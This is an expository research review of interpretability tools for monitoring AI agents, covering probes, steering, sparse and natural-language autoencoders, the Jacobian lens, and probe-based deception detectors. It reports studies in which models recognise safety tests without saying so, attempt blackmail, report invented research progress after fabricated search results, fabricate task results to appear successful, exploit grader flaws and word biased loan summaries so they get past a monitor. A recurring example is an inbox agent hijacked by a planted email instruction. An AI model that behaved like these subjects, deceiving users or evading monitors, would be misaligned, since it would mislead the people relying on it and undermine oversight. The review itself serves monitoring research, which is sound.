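In steering, a more general form of this test, a researcher adds a vector v to the activations during generation, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. To test the inbox probe, the researcher could use the probe's own weights as v. If the agent relies on that direction to recognise planted instructions, adding it should make the agent more cautious with harmless emails, and removing it should make the agent easier to hijack.

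The result needs a comparison with a random vector of the same length, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Even a clear success shows only that the model responds when a researcher pushes its activations in that direction, not that the direction normally drives its behaviour. A failure is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

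### Prompted probes and sparse autoencoders

A plain probe depends on what the model computed while reading the text. In prompted probing, the developer adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trains the probe on the activations from just before the model answers. The question can make the model gather relevant information at that point, but it requires extra computation.

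A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and some correspond to recognisable things, such as numbers ending in 91. Tillman and Mossing's dictionary had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token during training. Taking the maximum across tokens makes more sense with features than with raw activations, because a high value for one feature is meaningful by itself. Tillman and Mossing trained a probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes.

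In April 2025 Tillman and Mossing compared how well these methods detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, probes on sparse autoencoder features did about as well, and both usually beat plain probes. Combining the two methods helped little. Simply asking the model was a reasonable baseline, but every kind of probe was much better at detecting the model's own false answers.

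When the researchers trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain probes that had scored similarly on English. The prompted probes still performed well. None of the tasks involved an agent's intent, so the probes might rank differently there. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a deceptive model might treat the added question as a cue to collude with the system it is supposed to be monitoring. A plain probe doesn't add a question, so it gives the model no such cue.

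In later work at Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders in an investigation, where nobody knows beforehand which property to look for. The model they used in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had deliberately been trained badly. It exploited dozens of supposed flaws in the systems that grade AI models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent had to discover the motive that linked these habits. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but did not reliably help the agent find the motive. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded less than 3% of the time with existing tools, and 12–15% of the time with a new tool that describes activations in English.

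### Natural language autoencoders

The new tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to produce the original vector. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

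‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller distance.

This objective doesn't require anyone to label what an activation means, but it doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the initial training, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. In the finished systems, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely worsened reconstruction, so the two models had probably not developed a private code.

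The descriptions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average vector and 100% is perfect reconstruction.

The most discussed result concerns models that recognise a safety test without mentioning it. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6. These signs appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. In one blackmail test, a description of the model's activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

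To get these percentages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript if a grader flagged any of the descriptions. The percentages don't estimate how often the model believed it was in a test, because the method can both count harmless transcripts and miss suspicions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of harmless transcripts would count. On the blackmail test, the method found fewer cases than reading the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short stretch where the model raised the subject.

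The method's flag rate is more informative when compared across settings. The method flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts from ordinary work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests. The flag rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

The model's true belief about whether it is being tested can't be observed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should have changed. The measure was higher on tests than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although some of these differences were within the noise. These checks make it likely that the descriptions pick up something about test recognition, but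 they don't show whether the percentages are accurate.

### Checking whether a description is true

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. If a false description always accompanied a certain activation, the reconstructor could use it to rebuild that activation as well as it could from a true one.

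*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor from one publicly released system to judge descriptions of activations. The reconstructor ranked a description of the right activation above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher in only 60.2% of 35 cases. Chance is 50% and the standard error is 6.7 points, so the sample is too small to show whether the reconstructor could tell the two apart. The altered claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it. The experiment did not cover claims about what the model intends, which can't be checked that way.

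The descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a text about Korean history could name a source the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too inconsistent to show whether a particular claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) adds a second reconstructor that did not train alongside the verbalizer. This guards against the verbalizer and the first reconstructor sharing conventions that nobody else can interpret.

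An intervention gives stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also included an instruction that showed even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between these vectors to the model's activations made it choose odd numbers much more often, while a random vector had less effect. The edit did not mention an odd number, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

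Another approach is to set up cases where the answer is known. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In one test, they gave the model clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the runs where it invented a result without admitting it. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the invention was represented internally. This resembles the case of the inbox agent that summarises emails it never opened. However, the scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare versions of the autoencoder.

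The same test shows why the best way to pool activations depends on the property being detected. Signs of invention were spread over the whole invented passage, so averaging activations over a longer stretch helped until the stretch became longer than the passage. In models trained to keep a secret word, signs of the word were concentrated at the start of the reply, so any averaging diluted them.

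Bazzani and Mossing also found that all their measures improved over the first 100 training steps, but some then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for the last 50 steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

One of their tests comes closer to predicting behaviour. When Qwen3-8B gave the wrong answer suggested by a misleading hint, a judge used the description to decide whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the judge's accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related result by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders. None was better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's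 behaviour. For an operator who wants to know what an agent will do, this is a more serious limitation than the invented details.

The computation required also limits the method. Describing every token of a 1,000-token email would mean generating about 500,000 tokens, so an operator monitoring a live agent could describe only a few chosen positions, such as the end of the prompt. Training also takes a lot of computation, but Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that a trained system can be reused on lightly modified versions of its model, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model they tried.

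### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, produces a list of single words instead of a description. It takes much less compute to run and leaves less room for invented content, because no second language model writes the output. The method is based on which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later, if an activation changed slightly.

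For one prompt, calculus gives the answer as a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The table for a single prompt mixes the general meaning of an activation with its role in that prompt. The researchers therefore averaged over 1,000 prompts, and over all pairs of an earlier position t and a position t′ at or after it:

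J = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h(t)

This method uses one fixed matrix, J, for each layer. It reads an activation h by multiplying it by J and then applying the model's usual step for turning its final layer into scores for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Each token also has a direction in the activations, and pushing an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to write that token.

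"J-space" means the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but seems to matter far more to deliberate reasoning than that share suggests.

The evidence comes from swap experiments. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout of the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with a strength of 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" would then have 0.5 along "spider" and 3 along "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

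Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a random replacement from the same category produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8". Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number.

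The researchers also tested whether one concept serves many purposes. If so, replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, language and continent the model gives. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept was weak in the readout, so the lens may not have captured the representation the model was using.

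Another experiment compared the lens with an ordinary probe. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a probe direction for the unspoken concept and split it into the part inside J-space and the part outside. The inside part held about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering J-space at later layers. So most of the probe direction had little direct influence on the answer.

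In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens readout at the text of those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud" before the model had written its reply. The model then reported invented research progress without mentioning the results. In this single case, the lens showed that the model had registered the attack, but not whether it would respond honestly.

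In the blackmail scenario, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model still declined in most runs, so recognising the test was only one reason it behaved well. The test-recognition percentages for Opus 4.6 don't provide this kind of causal evidence.

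A word in the readout means that, averaged over many contexts, the activation makes the model more likely to write that word. As the Spanish passage showed, the model may not be using the concept on this occasion, and testing whether it is requires swapping or removing the concept. The readout also doesn't show how words relate to each other. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "forward", "files" and "refuse" would not show whether the agent planned to forward the files or to refuse. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to phrases. To check whether the ranking of phrases follows the activation, it exchanges the activations while keeping the candidate phrases fixed.

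An empty readout is harder to interpret than a suspicious one. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the readout unless the researchers asked a question that required the count. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might bypass J-space in the same way.

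## Is the action decided before the written reasoning begins?

A probe at the end of the prompt can detect a decision only if the agent has already made it. If the inbox agent has in effect decided to forward the files by the time it finishes reading the stranger's email, an operator could stop it before it writes anything. If it decides during its reasoning, the probe can at best estimate how such prompts usually turn out. The timing also affects how far to trust the chain of thought, because reasoning that follows a decision may only justify it.

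Experiments in 2026 have produced conflicting evidence, partly because a successful probe can detect a decision, a predisposition or the next word the agent will write. A decision fixes the action regardless of later reasoning, whereas a predisposition makes an action likely but can still be overturned by reasoning. Just before the agent writes "forward", its activations must support that word, even if the full sentence is "I should not forward these files".

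Before the reasoning starts, a probe can at most recover how likely each action is. The activations at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt, but models usually choose each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to different actions. Suppose the agent forwards the files in 30 of 100 runs from the same prompt. The activations before the first reasoning token are the same in all 100 runs, so a probe at that position could at most recover the 30% rate, not predict which runs will end with the files being forwarded. The action is already decided at that point only if nearly every run ends in the same action.

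A probe may predict the action before the written reasoning begins only because the prompt's wording makes the action obvious. A text-only baseline tests for this with a classifier that predicts the action from the words of the prompt, without any activations. If half the test prompts ask the agent to send an email and half ask what a word means, counting words would predict the tool calls almost perfectly. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on those prompts would then show little more than that the activations encode the request.

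### Choices that are readable early

The most direct evidence for early decisions comes from Esakkiraja and colleagues, who studied two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used requests from the When2Call benchmark and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), some of which need one of the available tools and some of which don't. A linear probe applied before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80% of cases.

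The researchers then tried to change the decisions. They took the average difference between activations before tool calls and activations before other responses, and steered the models along it in either direction. The strongest steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction (the abstract gives 7% as the lower end). Steering with vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

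The written reasoning often supported the action that steering pushed the model toward. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play songs, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models judged the When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed on how to classify 58 cases, including 53 in which Qwen3-4B had justified the call with invented facts, default values or user wishes.

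These flips don't show that the action was fixed before the reasoning. The researchers computed the vector from early activations but kept adding it while the model reasoned and answered, so it could have changed the decision at any point. Qwen3-4B was also harder to flip when it answered without reasoning. At the strongest setting, adding the vector produced a tool call in 29% of the When2Call cases without reasoning, against 62% with it. This difference would be odd if the reasoning only justified a finished decision, although a longer output also gives the vector more tokens to affect.

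Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline either. This matters because some When2Call prompts may offer no tools, in which case anyone could predict from the text that the model won't call one.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, predicted whether a model needs a tool, not whether it will call one. Their tasks included arithmetic, from 235 × 48 to trillion-scale calculations, and factual questions, from the capital of France to facts about invented places. They first had each model answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 unseen tasks.

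The models often acted against this information. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without tools. When told to use tools sparingly, the models skipped necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones, and asking them to reason first helped only partly. Sun and colleagues then used the probe's prediction to write the opening of the model's response, for example "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

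The early activations therefore contained good information about whether a tool was needed, but one sentence could still change the action. This makes the title's "already know" defensible, though it would not justify saying "already decided". The comparisons with prompting also don't show how well a text-only classifier would do, and it could use the size of the numbers in a multiplication as a strong clue.

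### A decision that forms late

*Why2Speak* includes the text-only control and reaches a different result. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B part of a synthetic group conversation and had it reason and then decide whether to speak, for example after a factual error or an undefined term. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only word counts, with more weight on rarer words, reached 0.631, and the difference was within the variation between test splits.

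The probe did no better for most of the reasoning. Its AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

Reasoning also changed what the model did. The same model spoke in 98.9% of the moments that called for silence when it had to answer at once, but in 23.2% when it reasoned first. Its immediate answers would therefore have been a poor guide to its behaviour after reasoning.

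Before the reasoning began, the activations did contain information about the kind of problem in the conversation. A probe identified the correct kind out of five about half the time, compared with 20% by chance, but its accuracy fell to about a third by the end of the reasoning. In the inbox case, the equivalent would be an agent that has registered a planted instruction but hasn't yet decided what to do about it.

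The experiment that followed the decision through the reasoning used only 196 examples and four positions. Most of the probing used three-line extracts. On complete conversations, the early probe did modestly better than the text-only baseline, so the researchers don't claim that its advantage is always near zero. The jump at the end is also ambiguous, because the model may have written its conclusion by then and the probe may be picking it up from the text.

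The researchers also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted this version's choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. This shows that a probe can detect a choice at that position. However, the next token this version writes is the choice itself, so the probe may have detected the word the model was about to write.

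### Reading the next word

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this possibility with puzzles with several named candidates for the answer. They took correct solutions by Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in which the reasoning named a wrong candidate before the right one, and trained two probes of the same design on the token just before the first wrong candidate was named. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name, and the other predicted its final answer.

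For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 86.7% and 24.0%. The final answer became readable when the model was about to write it. A probe recovered the answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first named it in its conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before. Someone who tested only that last position could easily think the probe had detected a settled decision, when it had only detected the word the model was about to write.

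Several controls support this interpretation. The next candidate here is always a wrong one, so with five candidates, a probe that learned only to rule out the right answer would be correct one time in four instead of one in five. Han and colleagues therefore used one in four as chance for the next-name probe. Its accuracy fell to about chance when they shuffled the training labels or moved it to a random position elsewhere in the reasoning.

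They also tested whether the final-answer probe was too weak by adding a vector for the right answer to Qwen3.5-4B's activations and retraining the probe. The probe recovered the answer 97.5% of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at a thirtieth. It would therefore probably have detected even a fairly weak answer signal of this form, though the model could represent its answer in some other way.

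The same paper contains a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, a more flexible probe recovered both the model's final answer and the next letter it would mention, but predicted the final answer much more accurately. Its accuracy was 62.8 points above always guessing the most common letter for the final answer, and 23.0 points above for the next letter. Even at positions before the model had mentioned any option, the advantage for the final answer was 40.2 points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was tracking what the model would say.

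Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. They tried to separate these factors, but some of the probes failed to train. They also tried to steer the final answer, but it changed in none of 400 cases, so the attempt provides no evidence about what causes the answer. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The next name changed to match in 70.0% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%.

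### Settled does not mean right

An agent that works in several steps can also settle partway through a task. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) studied this by having Llama-3.1-70B search for evidence to answer questions. They ran the agent ten times on each of 100 questions and measured how similar its activations were across runs at the same step. The agent has settled in this sense at step four, for example, if its activations at that step are nearly the same in all ten runs.

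When runs had more similar activations at step four, the number of steps they took varied less (correlation −0.35). This is partly because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar activations and behave alike. Similarity between the retrieved texts predicted stability better (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the activations added no detectable predictive power. The correlation with activation similarity was also confined to easy questions, where it was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on hard ones.

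The measure doesn't reliably indicate whether the agent is right. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 on those where it consistently gave a wrong answer, a difference within the noise. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its behaviour 28% less variable than neutral filler of the same length did, but didn't improve accuracy. Mehta and Datta advise against general use of such an instruction because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

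A monitor given activations from three partial runs could predict, with an average AUROC of 0.81, whether a question would produce stable or variable behaviour. This could help an operator decide which questions should get extra computation or human review. It is less suitable for stopping a harmful first action, because the inbox agent would have to go through four steps several times before the monitor could produce a score.

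### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used one method on four kinds of yes-or-no question, which makes it easier to see the effect of the task. Their probe predicted the answer a model would give after reasoning, from its activations just before. Averaging their results over five small models gives:

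| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Change with reasoning | Probe AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | +9.7 points | 0.75 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 72.2% | +9.4 points | 0.91 |
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | +1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Acceptability of social behaviour | 85.8% | −0.2 points | 0.996 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that early probes tend to do worse on tasks where reasoning is more useful. Logical deduction fits this pattern, but the sports questions benefited almost as much from reasoning, and their answers were far more predictable. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, yet its answers were also the easiest to predict. A task's accuracy without reasoning is a better guide to how well early probes do, though four tasks are too few to establish a rule. Plausibly, a probe can read the answer early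 when the model can work it out while reading the question.

Even those answers may not be decisions. On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a misleading version that implied the opposite answer. Every model changed its answer more than half the time, although the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. An answer that changes this easily is a predisposition by the definition above. These models also had no special training in reasoning. Cox and colleagues tried one reasoning model, and had some success predicting its answer but little in changing it by steering.

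Differences between models can't explain everything, since the results also differ within Qwen3-8B. Its decision to speak was hard to read for most of its reasoning, while its exam answers were readable before it had mentioned an option. The probes and positions also differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, Qwen3-8B is bad at judging whether to interrupt a conversation, and its choice may vary from run to run. If it does, the limit on early probes applies, and even a perfect probe would score poorly before the reasoning begins.

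In the inbox attack, the action could be decided before or during the written reasoning. Obeying a stranger's instruction takes one tool call and hardly any reasoning, so a probe may well be able to detect the tendency to obey when the agent finishes reading the email. But an agent that has to work out how to get the files past a filter would probably form that plan as it reasons, and a probe used before then would miss it.

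Researchers who claim that an agent has decided before it reasons first need to compare their probe with a text-only baseline. Word counts make a weak baseline, because a probe can beat them by using information about the prompt's meaning that word counts don't capture, even if the agent has not decided. A stricter test would be to have a second language model predict the action from the same prompt. Researchers should also run each prompt many times and report how often the action changes. If they probe partway through the reasoning, they need to test for the next word at the same position, as Han and colleagues did.

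None of these studies combines all of these controls, and even together the controls wouldn't show whether the early state causes the action. A researcher could test this by steering the model only at the end of the prompt, letting it reason undisturbed, and comparing the result with the effect of a random push of the same size. If the action changed and stayed changed, the early state would have had a lasting effect. If the model reasoned its way back to its original action, the probe would have detected at most a predisposition.

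## Can deception or harm be predicted from activations before it appears?

A probe for deception is much harder to check than one that predicts tool calls. If the inbox agent summarises an email it never opened, the transcript shows that the summary is false, but not whether the agent was mistaken, playing a part or lying. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways, so two "deception detectors" may detect different things.

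In the earliest of these experiments, Azaria and Mitchell (*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, 2023) trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The model only had to process the statement, not deceive anyone. In February 2025 Apollo Research tested linear probes in fictional scenarios that encouraged the model to deceive. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues instructed six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions.

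Boxo and colleagues applied their probe to the last token of the finished argument. Its accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for larger ones, and above 90% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. They then repeatedly removed the direction the probe had used and trained a new probe. This revealed about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter one, so there was no single "deception direction". They concede that a wrong argument written on request may not be true deception. Their probe also worked only after the model had written the argument.

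### Predicting a cover-up

In a test more relevant to operators, Li and colleagues gave agents running on Qwen3-14B ordinary tasks that contained an obstacle: a broken tool, a file without the necessary information, a decoy file, or a longer workflow that lacked either its download tool or its target file. They counted an agent as honest if it admitted the problem, and as deceptive if it guessed, simulated a result, substituted another source or fabricated a file to appear successful. They trained the detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on another 500, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs.

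The detector could use only what came before the decisive step, the first one that reveals how the run will turn out. Suppose the inbox agent gets an error from the mail server, tries other approaches until step 8, and at step 9 writes a summary of messages it never opened. Step 9 is decisive, so the detector gets steps 1 to 8. In the hardest version of the test, it also loses the seven steps just before step 9, which leaves only step 1.

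For each run, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens the agent had written in each step, and then over the steps, separately at every layer. A neural network learned a kernel, a measure of how similar two of these averaged records are. Training adjusted the kernel to separate the honest runs from the deceptive ones as clearly as possible, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. The detector compares a new run's distance from each group, which simplifies to

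score = 2 × (mean similarity to deceptive runs − mean similarity to honest runs) + constant

where the constant depends only on the training runs. A run with an average similarity of 0.7 to the deceptive runs and 0.5 to the honest ones would score 0.4 plus the constant.

The detector's AUROC was 0.894 when it used every step before the decisive one. A detector trained and tested without the last seven steps did just as well, at 0.904. Li and colleagues also tested the detectors, without retraining, on the opening steps of each run. The average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, which is barely better than chance, and 0.800 after ten.

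The detector flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive test runs (86%) and 48 of the 250 honest ones (19%). The researchers then tried to change how the flagged runs ended by steering the model, adding the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at every layer. Of the 216 deceptive runs, 121 (56.0%) became honest, 88 stayed deceptive and 7 produced invalid output. Thirteen of the 48 honest runs became deceptive.

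Adding the direction therefore affects what the agent does. But Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with adding a random vector of the same size, and the direction may simply make the model more likely to mention obstacles.

### What the detector may be picking up

The result from seven steps earlier is less impressive than it looks. The test includes only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one, and Li and colleagues don't report how many runs that left. Those runs seem to have been easier to classify. In their table, all eight detectors scored higher on this earliest window than on any other, even though removing the most recent evidence shouldn't normally make prediction easier.

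Counting back from the decisive step also uses information that a live monitor wouldn't have, because researchers can locate that step only after the run. If deceptive agents tend to keep trying longer before they invent something, "seven steps before" falls at a later stage of the task for them than for honest agents. A detector could then succeed by recognising the stage.

Counting from the start avoids this problem, so the rise from 0.512 to 0.800 is a better guide to live use. It also needs some caution, because fewer runs reach each later step, and most of the detectors were close to chance after eleven steps. A detector trained specifically on opening steps might do better.

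Li and colleagues don't explain who or what labelled the runs, or how they located each decisive step. If they sometimes placed it too late, the evidence could include the beginning of a cover-up, although this would matter less for the earlier windows. A label can also describe the agent's conduct correctly but be wrong about its state. For example, an agent that uses the decoy file may believe it has found the right one.

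The detector might also be recognising the situation. The test set has equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs overall, but may not within each type of task. If nearly every agent with a decoy file deceived, the detector could predict the outcome just by recognising that task. Li and colleagues added a penalty during training to discourage this shortcut, but the penalty doesn't cover smaller differences within a task, such as whether an error message was clear or whether the agent had already started looking for a substitute.

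Much of this information would be visible in the transcript, and the paper has no text-only baseline. The researchers set the model to choose its most probable token each time, which removes most of the randomness that would otherwise make outcomes hard to predict from the situation. The AUROCs show that the activations contain information about how these runs will end, but not whether they predict it better than a careful reader of the same steps would.

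### Error, role play or lie

A text-only baseline would show whether the activations add anything beyond the text, but not whether the agent meant to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the lack of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to progress in this field. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. This excludes errors and false statements made without intent to deceive.

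A probe learns whichever distinction its training labels encode. If the label is "the statement was false", flagging an honest error counts as correct, just as flagging a lie does. If every false statement in the training data follows an instruction to deceive, the probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. It may then miss the inbox agent that invents a summary without being told to deceive.

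Smith and colleagues identify three ways an apparent example of deception can mislead. One is that the behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

Realistic cases can be harder to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, with a reward for favouring certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got past a monitor. The model may have planned to hide its bias, but because the training task was so narrow, the researchers expect that it just learned a habit of harsher wording. It isn't clear whether a deception detector should raise an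 alarm in this case.

Role play also creates ambiguity. Models usually don't deceive without prompting, so experimenters often put them in a story that calls for deception. The model may then be trying to mislead someone, or it may be following an instruction to play a dishonest character.

The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what the model appears to believe, so a model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may be sincere both times.

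Experiments can help separate these cases. To test whether the inbox agent's invented summary is strategic, a researcher could rerun the task and mention that the user can see the mail server's error log. An agent that was trying to fool the user would have a reason to stop, while one with a habit of filling gaps would probably carry on. This test requires many reruns and some confidence about what the agent believes in each. Smith and colleagues doubt that such confidence is always possible, because a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish and there may be no fact about what current models believe or aim for. They credit Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) with raising some of these problems earlier.

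This criticism implies only that nobody can yet measure how well probes detect deception, not that they fail to detect it. It applies equally to monitoring text or asking the model whether it lied.

One reply is to take the labels from the model's chain of thought, where a plan to deceive may appear in plain words. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but not as a lasting solution. Another problem is that the examples would all be plans the model wrote down, while operators most need a probe for plans it doesn't write down. Another reply is to leave intent out of the definition.

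### Detecting statements the model believes to be false

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, take this second approach. Their target is a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model itself believes to be false, whatever its motive. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The context clearly supports it, for example because a tool result states it.
- The model states it when nothing pushes it either way, but states the opposite under pressure.
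- The model could not have done well in training without absorbing it.

By this definition, a statement the model believes is false counts as a knowing falsehood even if the model is wrong and the statement is true. A misleading statement that the model believes is literally true doesn't count.

The researchers trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the text alone shows whether the model said something false. They made about three-quarters of these by taking existing material and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with a true or false reply. The labels have an estimated error rate of just 0.74%, but most of the examples are artificial and only 5.5% contain any reasoning.

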